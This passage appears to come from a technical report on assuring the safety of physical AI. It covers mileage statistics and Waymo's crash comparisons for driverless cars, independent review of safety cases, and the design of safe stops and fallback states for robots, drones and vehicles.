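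Proof is more useful for the warehouse robot's conventional safety controller. If the controller's behaviour depends on 12 on/off signals, it has 4,096 possible states, and a computer can check every one to confirm that the drive power is off whenever someone is in the protective zone.

### Operation with and without a supervisor

A safety driver lets developers test a vehicle in real traffic with someone ready to correct its mistakes, but those corrections make the results hard to interpret. If the driver brakes and there is no crash, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Developers replay such moments in simulation to find out, so the answer again depends on the simulator. Interventions per mile are a poor measure of safety because a nervous driver intervenes more often than a relaxed one. Supervision can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian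 in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone.

Once the supervisor leaves, the crash record reflects what the vehicle does on its own. That record is the best evidence of real-world safety, but the public bears the risk while the company collects the data, and serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous vehicle can go a long time without one.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a vehicle crashes at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The probability that it completes *n* miles without a crash is *e*^(−*λn*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician sets this probability to 5%:

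*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

California requires cars to drive at least 50,000 miles in each test phase. If they do so without a crash, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash in about 17,000 miles. Any lower crash rate remains plausible.

By the same rule, the warehouse robot's sixty successful braking tests rule out only a failure rate above about 5%. The measured distances are more informative than the number of passes because they show a margin, which can't be measured for rare crashes. The longest stopping distance was 0.79 metres, and the zone was 0.95 metres.

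*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, a company's vehicles would have to drive 3/(1.2 × 10⁻⁸), or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a slightly lower death rate and calculated 275 million miles, which they estimated would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, an older post by Koopman, estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death at its pace of the time, just over 50,000 rides a week, which is about a tenth of what it provides now.

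A vehicle whose true death rate is half the human rate will probably fail this test, because it should cause 1.5 deaths on average in 250 million miles and has only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the upper bound becomes 4.74/*n*, and the company needs about 395 million miles in total. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout the test.

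### Using prior evidence and lesser injuries

Earlier evidence can reduce the mileage. Suppose that simulation and track tests have left an assessor 80% confident that a car almost never causes deaths, with a 20% chance that it is only as safe as a human driver. Each clean mile makes the second possibility less likely. By Bayes' rule, its probability falls to 5% when

0.2*e*^(−*x*)/(0.8 + 0.2*e*^(−*x*)) = 0.05

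where *x* is the number of deaths expected at the human rate. The solution is *x* = 1.56, which corresponds to 130 million miles instead of 250 million. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial 80%. If that figure came from a poor simulator, the car has not earned the shorter test.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a more cautious method, which assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that fit a few stated judgements. In their example, a car that has driven in a city through the winter continues driving there in the summer. For each season, they assume 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. They also assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method gives at least 84.4% confidence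 that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. They estimate that those winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The gain is modest, and further winter driving adds little because the starting beliefs limit the result. This limit seems right for a safety argument, since without it a company could make up for missing evidence in one place by driving enough in another. The example assumes the software doesn't change, so reusing evidence after an update needs further assumptions.

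Another way to reduce the mileage needed is to count less severe events, which are far more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers where it operates are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a car is no worse than human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death occur at a rate of 0.21 per million miles, so the same test would take about 14 million miles.

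Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that the two fall together. Their ratio is fairly stable among human drivers, but driverless cars have different crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify American crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which minor crashes Jang excluded. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also less common. The smaller share of single-vehicle crashes is probably favourable, since such crashes cause many human drivers' deaths. But a machine that fails rarely but at full speed could have few injury crashes and a high death rate.

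### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest body of evidence from unsupervised operation comes from Waymo, which publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
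|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle or its human-driven equivalent | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes amounts to about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. Waymo counts any crash that injured someone, inside or outside its car, even if the crash was someone else's fault. Its data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

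Waymo makes two main adjustments to the benchmark. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense city centres have more crashes, and it raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, so Waymo's rate is lower with or without it. Waymo also counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the crash rate makes its cars look much worse than they are.

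The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the Waymo car is probably the one in front in many of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

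A study by Teoh and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety answers the most obvious criticism, that Waymo assesses its own safety. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an article in The Argument, conceded that third-party analysis would be more credible but said that nobody else had done it. Teoh and colleagues read 736 incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. For about 50 million driverless Waymo miles to the end of 2024, they found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

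The two studies agree closely on injuries, which is encouraging because their methods differ. Teoh and colleagues did not add unreported crashes or weight by neighbourhood, so their human injury rate was 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. Instead, they removed Waymo's minor crashes. But both studies rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, so only the analysis is independent.

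A more serious complication is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. In his sample, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone in the car. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, there would have been about 285 if every car had been occupied, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but the injury figure probably still overstates how much better the cars drive.

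Other critics object to the human benchmark. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses stricter comparisons than the average driver, such as an attentive driver or a careful and competent one. Waymo says that it has compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in other research, but that it cannot calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe".

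In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, Sataua (2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may have been driven by what is effectively a different machine. Waymo correctly answers that recent miles dominate the total. More than four fifths of the miles date from after 2024, but these still combine many software releases, and the average could hide a dangerous release that ran for two weeks. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it cannot settle the freeway dispute that led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026.

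The evidence is weaker for crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction in these crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Allowing only for random variation, the reduction would still be at least 85%. However, Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report. With so few crashes, a few unknown cases could noticeably change the estimate.

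Miller says the group Impact NYC has wrongly claimed that Waymo cars have more crashes with a serious injury or death per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Waymo reports about one such crash per 90 million miles. The for-hire fleet would need a lower rate than that, but American drivers average more than one death over the same distance. The claim could be true only if Impact NYC counted Waymo's crashes differently.

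Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so roughly six would be expected over Waymo's total distance. The difference would be clear only if Waymo had been in no more than one. As a substitute, the company reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulator is credible, these results suggest that deaths will fall too.

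Outsiders cannot repeat the full comparison for Waymo's competitors, because those companies publish little or no mileage and federal rules do not require them to. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. Jang's method works without mileage and can include every operator, but it compares only the mix of crashes, so a company that crashed ten times as often as another could get the same result. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month and place, separately for driving with and without a supervisor.

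## Getting the evidence reviewed independently

A developer decides which tests to run, which results go into the safety case and which doubts to write down. Even an honest team can share a blind spot, as the team that prepared the Nimrod safety case did, so someone outside the team should check the work. The value of that check depends on whom the reviewer answers to and what they examine.

### Degrees of independence

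ISO 26262 distinguishes three degrees of independence between a reviewer and the people who produced the work. At I1 the reviewer is a different person, at I2 someone from another team with a different direct superior, and at I3 someone whose management, resources and authority over the product's release are separate from the developers'. The standard calls for I3 in the functional safety assessment of an ASIL D item, but a large company can provide this in-house. IEC 61508 is stricter and calls for an assessor from a separate organisation at SIL 4.

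Internal reviewers see early drafts and can question the engineers at any time, but they work for an employer that wants to release the product. An outside firm is under less pressure to approve it, although it may hope for the next contract. Many such firms are accredited, meaning that an accreditation body has checked their competence and impartiality against a standard such as ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection bodies. The accreditation body does not repeat the firms' inspections.

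Accreditation also does not guarantee that an inspection body is fully independent. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines three types. A type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying or using the items it inspects. A type B body inspects only for its own parent organisation. A type C body may belong to a company that makes or supplies such items and still inspect for outside customers, provided it keeps inspection separate from that work.

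A government authority is usually the reviewer most independent of the developer, and it can refuse permission. But it often has few specialists of its own and contracts most of the examining to a private technical service.

### What the reviewer examines

Auditors of an organisation's processes check whether the company reliably finds and controls risks. Under the UN rules for driverless vehicles, they audit the safety management system. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the auditor would verify that the company looks for risks in advance as well as reacting to events, includes risks from third parties, and does this throughout the system's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in October 2026 that would rely on such processes and avoid product-specific tests of AI. This would spare authorities some very difficult testing,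 but a well-organised company could still release a model that fails to detect people in rain capes.

In a completeness audit, the auditor checks that the safety case covers every necessary topic and that each claim is linked to evidence. The auditor could confirm that the warehouse robot's stopping claim is linked to a report on sixty braking tests without asking whether the brakes were new. A technical assessor should ask that question, because the assessor judges whether the claims are true. Reviewers can also test the machine itself, which may reveal problems that aren't in the documents.

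According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts within the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case during self-assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits its completeness. This division makes some sense, because the developers understand the design best and an outsider is more likely to notice a missing topic. But it leaves the most important judgement, whether the evidence is sound, to the least independent people. Anyone relying on a UL 4600 assessment should therefore ask who made that judgement.

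### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the warehouse company wants an outside inspection of the picking robot's moving base before it accepts delivery. The law does not require one, because a conventional scanner handles the protective stop.

The developer and the inspection firm first agree on the *scope*, which is the protective stop on one model of robot, with named versions of the scanner, controller and software. The arm is out of scope. They also write down the pass criteria, since these are harder to agree on fairly once the results are known.

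The assessor then reads the documents, including the hazard analysis, the safety case, the circuit diagrams and a list of every test, even failed and abandoned ones. Without that list, the assessor would see only the tests the developer chose to present.

There may be too many records to read in full, so the assessor takes a sample. If 20 out of 400 records contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one. If only one record is wrong, the chance falls to 7.5%. The assessor therefore reads every record that supports the protective stop and samples the rest. The assessor should pick the sample, because a developer could steer it away from the weak records.

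The *witnessed tests* come next. The assessor picks a robot from the delivery, has the developer fit worn brakes and load it fully, and measures its stops from 1.2 m/s. The robot takes 1.20 metres to stop instead of the expected 1.02, which leaves only 0.05 metres of its 1.25-metre zone. A technician, annoyed by false stops caused by dust, had set the scanner to confirm each object over several extra scans. This added 0.15 seconds, during which the robot travels another 0.18 metres. The developer's own tests had used a robot with the original setting.

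The assessor records two major *findings*, meaning problems that block the certificate: the scanner setting and the lack of evidence about people who walk towards the robot while it brakes. The assessor describes each problem but leaves the remedy to the developer, because an assessor who designs a remedy would later have to judge their own work.

*Closure* requires more than restoring the setting on one robot, so the developer also checks the other robots, puts the setting behind a password and adds it to the inspection at the start of each shift. The assessor repeats the stops, measures about 1.02 metres and closes the finding. The other finding stays open because the developer still has no evidence about walking people.

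The two sides can then narrow the scope so that the *certificate* covers how reliably the robot stops and within what distance, but not the broader claim that the base poses an acceptably low risk to people. Its stated limits include the robot model, the software versions, the scanner setting, the maximum load and speed, and dry, level floors. It excludes the arm, dropped goods and collisions with people who walk into the robot's path. A manager who reads only the title might wrongly think the certificate allows school visits.

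### Audits and confirmatory tests under the UN rules

The draft GTR No. 26 requires periodic independent internal and external audits of the safety management system, according to Sidley. Authorities also judge whether the manufacturer's test environments are suitable, and may require demonstrations or further tests.

The Dutch vehicle authority already uses a similar sequence for driver-assistance systems that rely on end-to-end models. According to *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), the authority audits the whole organisation, assesses the safety concept and the simulation tools, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. It then reviews the safety concept again before deciding. The second review is valuable because the road tests may have disproved something that looked convincing on paper. Gouweleeuw and Mostert also want manufacturers to involve the authority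 as early as possible. This can prevent expensive mistakes, but the authority may find it harder to reject a design it has helped shape.

In a confirmatory test, the assessor checks the manufacturer's results by rerunning some scenarios or adding new ones. The European Commission has proposed letting assessors do this in simulation, within the limits of the simulator (GlobalAutoRegs). The engineering society SAE has proposed wording under which these tests verify whether the manufacturer's testing is "accurate", with an exception for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly (GlobalAutoRegs). Checking accuracy is a realistic aim. Twenty successful runs would rule out only a failure rate above about 14%, so they are weak evidence of safety by themselves. But if the manufacturer reported no collisions in twenty scenarios and the assessor saw two in the same twenty, the rest of the manufacturer's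 data would also be in doubt.

An assessor who only repeats the manufacturer's scenarios cannot find the ones the manufacturer left out. Another SAE proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor identify missing scenarios and request more evidence under agreed protocols.

If a confirmatory test appears to show a violation, the manufacturer runs the same test under the proposed guidance. If the results agree, the manufacturer develops a remedy and gives the assessor evidence for it. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next (GlobalAutoRegs). This protects the manufacturer against an assessor's faulty measurement, but it works poorly for learned software. A car that fails a scenario one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of passing all ten of ten repeat runs. An assessor with a reliable recording of the first failure should therefore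 not treat ten passes as refuting it.

The test laboratories may not be accredited. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's proposed guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for competent and impartial laboratories, but does not require accreditation to it. If a laboratory is not accredited, the assessor has to check the laboratory as well as its results.

### What reviewers receive

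| Reviewer | What it receives | What else it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| UN approval authority or its technical service | Safety management documents, the safety case and test evidence | Demonstrations, audits and more tests |
| California DMV | A comprehensive description of the safety case, plus operating data | Specific information about incidents on public roads |
| UL 4600 independent assessor | The safety case | Nothing by law |
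| NHTSA | Usually no safety case before sale | Records and sworn answers in an investigation |

California changed its definition of a safety case while drafting its 2026 rules. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department removed the word "completed" because manufacturers must keep refining a safety case throughout the system's life. The department also removed "compliance with" because no single standard covers the safety of automated driving. Manufacturers must instead explain which standards and methods they applied.

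The manufacturer submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which must include the core safety information listed in the regulations and explain how the evidence supports the case. It does not have to submit all the evidence, which the department says "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department expects to learn more from regular data reports and from the information it can request about incidents.

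The regulator's reason is fair, because a small office could not read every test log from a robotaxi company. But a description is the manufacturer's own account of its evidence. The manufacturer could accurately explain how 10,000 simulated runs support a claim and leave out the comparison that showed the simulator was unreliable. Requests about incidents would help only after something had gone wrong on the road. As a workable compromise, the manufacturer could submit an index of all its evidence, and the department could pick a few dozen records from it to read in full.

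In February 2026, Consumer Reports warned NHTSA in comments on the draft UN rules that, without independent assessment, safety cases could end up "functioning as unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough for public roads. It suggested that NHTSA direct the evaluation itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the system. The warning applies most directly to federal practice, where nobody has to approve a safety case before a vehicle is sold. California's department does review what it receives, so its weakness is narrower: it depends on the manufacturer's description.

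Consumer Reports also found public support for testing driverless cars. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that the cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

### NVIDIA inspects systems built on its own products

The chip maker NVIDIA sells computers and safety software for vehicles and robots under the name Halos. It also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects products that other companies build with Halos computers and software. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab to ISO/IEC 17020. The lab has 43 member companies, of which 16 work on vehicles, 23 on robots and four on both.

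The lab begins an inspection with a meeting where it hands over its checklists. It then conducts a series of audits, each ending with a list of open points, and issues a report. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, a certified product has passed "rigorous product documentation inspections" by the company's experts. They mainly check whether the customer has integrated the Halos parts correctly and applied the relevant safety and cybersecurity requirements. The customer then takes the certificate to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, to have the final system certified.

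NVIDIA argues that this saves time because its parts have already been assessed, so customers can concentrate on their own application. That is plausible, and few people are better placed than NVIDIA's staff to notice that a customer has wired a safety signal to the wrong input. But NVIDIA gains when customers use its products, and it has little reason to tell a customer that a different computer would be safer. Such a lab looks much more like a type C body than a type A one. NVIDIA also leads work on IEC 61508 and on TS 22440, the specification for AI in functional safety, so it helps write standards that inspectors apply.

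Agility Robotics is using the lab to inspect the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of its humanoid robot, Digit, before final certification elsewhere. The outside agency will still have to establish that Agility has identified the right hazards, that the robot detects people reliably enough where it will work, and that the whole machine responds in time, because an integration certificate doesn't establish any of these.

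Autonomous forklifts often stop inside trailers because their sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. In one of NVIDIA's example designs, cameras and a learned vision system watch the loading area, and the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions while the forklift is in the trailer and the area appears empty. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but a warehouse that installed the system would still need evidence that its own cameras cover the whole area and that the vision system hardly ever misses a worker. If it missed one, the forklift could approach that worker while its safety functions are muted.

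### How reviews fail

The simplest conflict of interest arises when the developer chooses and pays the assessor. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Judging a safety case takes more interpretation than measuring emissions, which probably leaves more room for leniency. A regulator could adopt the same remedy by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the assessors itself.

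The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of how delegated certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control function called MCAS more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and let a single sensor trigger it. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation experts concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because separate groups received information about it in fragments. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff acting for the FAA.

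The FAA delegated partly because the manufacturer had the expertise, and regulators of physical AI face the same shortage. A good assessor of a learned safety function has to understand both functional safety and machine learning, and developers compete for the few people who do. The UN forum's working party on automated vehicles has set up a workshop, which first met in October 2026, for sharing experience of applying the new rules. Its joint secretaries come from the TÜV Association, whose members sell inspections, and OICA, which represents the car makers that have to pass them (GlobalAutoRegs). They know the practical problems well, but both represent firms with a commercial interest in how the rules are applied.

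Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice a poor review and can also hamper the assessor. Britain has examined whether a supplier of driving software could get its own UN approval, so that authorities would not have to reassess the same software for every car model. According to the British paper, a supplier might withhold information, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible. A car maker that could not see the supplier's evidence would have trouble showing that the software suited its vehicle.

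A sound review can still mislead people who apply its certificate too widely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that individually verified parts can form an unsafe system if their assumptions conflict. For instance, the warehouse robot's scanner could work as certified while the route planner selected the wrong zone.

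## Designing the safe state

A certified protective stop helps only if stopping is the right thing to do. The designer has to choose the state the machine should end up in after something goes wrong, and how it will get there with the parts that still work. For a slow robot on a level floor, stopping and cutting power to the motors is almost always right, but a drone that switched off its motors at 60 metres would hit the ground at up to 120 km/h.

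### Ways of stopping a robot

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, when something has already gone wrong. A protective stop is part of normal operation. When a scanner detects a picker in the robot's zone, the robot halts and keeps its place in the task so that it can resume afterwards. The button cannot replace the scanner, because a picker with their back to the robot will not press it.

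IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | What the controls do | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove motor power at once | Mechanical brakes stop it abruptly, and goods may slide off |
| 1 | Slow the motors under control, then remove power | A smoother stop, if the motor control still works |
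| 2 | Slow the motors under control and leave the power on | It holds its position and can resume quickly |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power. Category 2 suits a short pause, but a safety-rated circuit must then check that the robot stays still.

In a category 0 stop, the motor drive usually performs *safe torque off*, which blocks the current that turns the motor but does not brake it. Moving wheels coast and a raised arm sinks, so the warehouse robot also needs brakes that electric current holds open and springs press shut when the current stops, including in a power failure.

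A Category 1 stop is gentler on the load, but it can delay braking if the drives fail. Suppose the safety controller commands the drives to slow the robot from 1.2 m/s and removes power after 0.9 seconds, slightly longer than a normal stop takes. If the drives fail to slow it, the robot travels 1.08 metres at full speed before its brakes start to close. A better design measures the deceleration and closes the brakes as soon as the speed fails to drop.

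After an emergency stop, releasing the stop button must not set the robot moving. Someone has to perform a *manual reset*, a deliberate action from a place where they can see the danger area, and then give a separate start command. Under ISO 13849, the reset takes effect only when the person releases the reset button, because a taped-down button would otherwise reset the machine every time.

Requiring a manual reset after every protective stop would make a mobile robot nearly useless in a busy aisle, so these robots commonly resume by themselves once the zone has been clear for a moment. Automatic restart is reasonable if the scanner covers every place where the robot could hurt someone when it starts. A picker kneeling beside the rear wheels would be outside the forward zone, so the developer needs either a scanner at the back or a rule that the robot first moves slowly straight ahead.

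### Stopping when the AI computer has failed

The warehouse robot's stop signal bypasses the computer that runs the vision model and route planner, because that computer could crash while its last speed command is still in force, or respond too slowly when overloaded. The wiring should also carry a signal continuously while motion is allowed, so that a cut cable stops the robot.

The AI computer can also send the safety controller a number that changes every 50 milliseconds. If no new number arrives for 150 milliseconds, the controller stops the robot, which has travelled another 0.18 metres by then. The number has to change because a frozen computer may keep repeating its last message.

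Chip makers now offer the same separation inside a single module. In NVIDIA's Halos system for robots, the logic that sends stop signals runs on a processor with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the main AI computer. When a camera is blocked or a connection drops, the logic switches the robot's onboard safety functions back on, and it discards reports that arrive too late. By the company's description, the stop should still work if the AI software crashes, but isolation doesn't help when the learned model fails to detect a worker.

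### How much space a stop needs

The warehouse safety case still has an open defeater, since its stopping distances assume that the person stands still. ISO 10218-2, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers whole installations, now contains a formula that lets both of them move:

*S* = *p*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *b* + *C* + *Z*

Here *p* is the person's speed, *v* the robot's speed, *r* the reaction time before braking begins, *s* the time the robot then takes to stop and *b* the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for the person's reach, since an outstretched hand can get to the robot before the rest of the body, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it has stopped.

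Suppose the developer lowers the top speed to 1.0 m/s and fits a faster scanner and stronger brakes. The reaction time is then 0.1 seconds and the stopping time 0.4 seconds. In those 0.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.80 metres, and the robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking. The gap has to be 1.1 metres before any allowance for reach or error.

These allowances can be larger than the rest of the required distance. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which covers how far safeguards must be from a hazard, sets the reach allowance for a horizontal sensing field at 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the height of the field. For a scanner 0.2 metres above the floor, the allowance is 1.12 metres. With a measurement error of 0.1 metres and the other terms included, the total is about 2.3 metres.

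Any delay in stopping increases the gap needed between the person and the robot, because both keep moving. If the developer routed the stop through the vision model and this added 0.3 seconds of computing, the person would cover another 0.48 metres and the robot another 0.30. The required gap would grow by 0.78 metres, from 1.1 to 1.88. This is a good practical reason to keep the AI computer out of the stop path, even when it works correctly.

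The result is much worse for the robot as originally built. At 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and worn brakes, it needs 3.34 metres before allowances, but its protective zone is only 1.25 metres long. At 0.4 m/s with the same worn brakes, it would need 1.22 metres. The developer could therefore add an outer zone in which the robot slows to 0.4 m/s whenever someone is present, and limit it to the same speed near blind corners. This would leave no allowance for reach, so some contacts would remain possible, but the robot's kinetic energy would be 24 joules instead of 216. The slowing would itself be a safety function, with its own required performance level.

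### Machines that cannot simply switch off

The warehouse robot is *fail-safe*, meaning that a failed part stops it from moving, which makes it safe. A *fail-operational* machine keeps enough of its function after a fault to reach a safe state that is some time or distance away. It needs a second power supply, a second computer and often a second set of motors, and the spares must not fail for the same reason as the originals. Engineers accept the expense when losing the function is itself dangerous.

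A humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, more than twice the energy of the moving warehouse robot. Standing still under power would avoid the fall, but that is a category 2 stop, which cannot serve as the emergency stop. The emergency stop can instead be a category 1 stop in which the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off.

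Kneeling takes a second or more and requires working joints and balance software. If either has failed, the robot will probably fall anyway, so the safe state also has to include its surroundings. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone 1.7 metres away by toppling, so its developer should add roughly that length to the separation distance. The 1.1 metres in the earlier example would become 2.8 metres. A humanoid working within arm's reach of people can't keep that distance, and a wheeled or otherwise stable base may be the only convincing answer.

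The right fallback for a drone depends on what it has lost. After losing its radio link, it can usually fly home. Without satellite positioning, it may not find home, so landing straight down can be better unless there is a road or a crowd below. After losing a motor, it may have only a parachute. A 10 kg drone falling freely from 60 metres would hit the ground with nearly 5,900 joules of kinetic energy, while a parachute that slows it to 5 m/s would reduce that to 125. But parachutes need height to open, and wind can carry them into traffic. Deliberately cutting the motors, called flight termination, still makes sense when an unresponsive drone is heading from empty fields towards a town.

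All these choices use energy. If a drone turns for home only when its battery is nearly empty, its only remaining safe state is to land directly below, so the operator has to set a reserve that covers the flight to the nearest prepared landing place.

Whether a surgical robot should keep holding tissue or let go depends on the step of the operation. A clamp that opens when the power fails could let an artery bleed, and an instrument that stays rigid while pulling on the bowel could tear it if the patient moves. A sensible default is to lock the arms with brakes, keep the current grip, and give the surgeon a mechanical way to open the jaws and withdraw the instrument by hand. This state is safe for only a few minutes, and only if staff have practised the release and can finish the operation without the robot, so their training is part of the evidence for the safety case.

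### The ladder for driverless vehicles

A stopped car is much safer than a falling drone, but a car needs time and a suitable place to stop. Braking from 120 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 11 seconds and 185 metres, and a car that lost all steering and braking at the start could not make a controlled stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recommended that vehicles remain able to make a controlled stop throughout a fallback, and that the mechanism that then holds them still should work without power.

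The consortium's paper ranks the outcomes a car should aim for when something goes wrong. With a minor fault, the car may still complete its trip, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads. A robotaxi, for example, might let its passenger out and continue to the depot. If the car cannot do that, it should leave the traffic lane and park. Stopping in the lane is the last resort, for cases such as a broken axle, a flooded road or conflicting readings from redundant sensors. If the driving system is too impaired to do any of these, a simpler backup has to stop the car. California's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to describe both the minimal risk condition and this backup, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

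The best safe state depends on the vehicle as well as the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway moves to the hard shoulder and brakes gently, while a slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar (a laser sensor) is damaged stops at once. The shuttle would have to drive partly blind to reach the kerb, and at its low speed a sudden stop would not surprise anyone much.

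A poorly designed system can still meet the definition of a minimal risk condition. Suppose a car's side sensors fail and it stops in its lane next to an empty shoulder, because its software cannot change lanes without them. The car has reached the best condition it can, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the *attainable* condition. The Center contrasts this with the *expected* condition, which takes into account the limits of the vehicle and the road but not those of the driving system. Under the expected condition, this car should have reached the shoulder. This standard is fairer because a company could otherwise make its task easier by building a less capable fallback.

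Even the best attainable stop may be too dangerous to count as a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows earlier work by Stolte and colleagues in using "safe state" only for a state without unreasonable risk. A car stopped around a blind bend on a fast road may be in its minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

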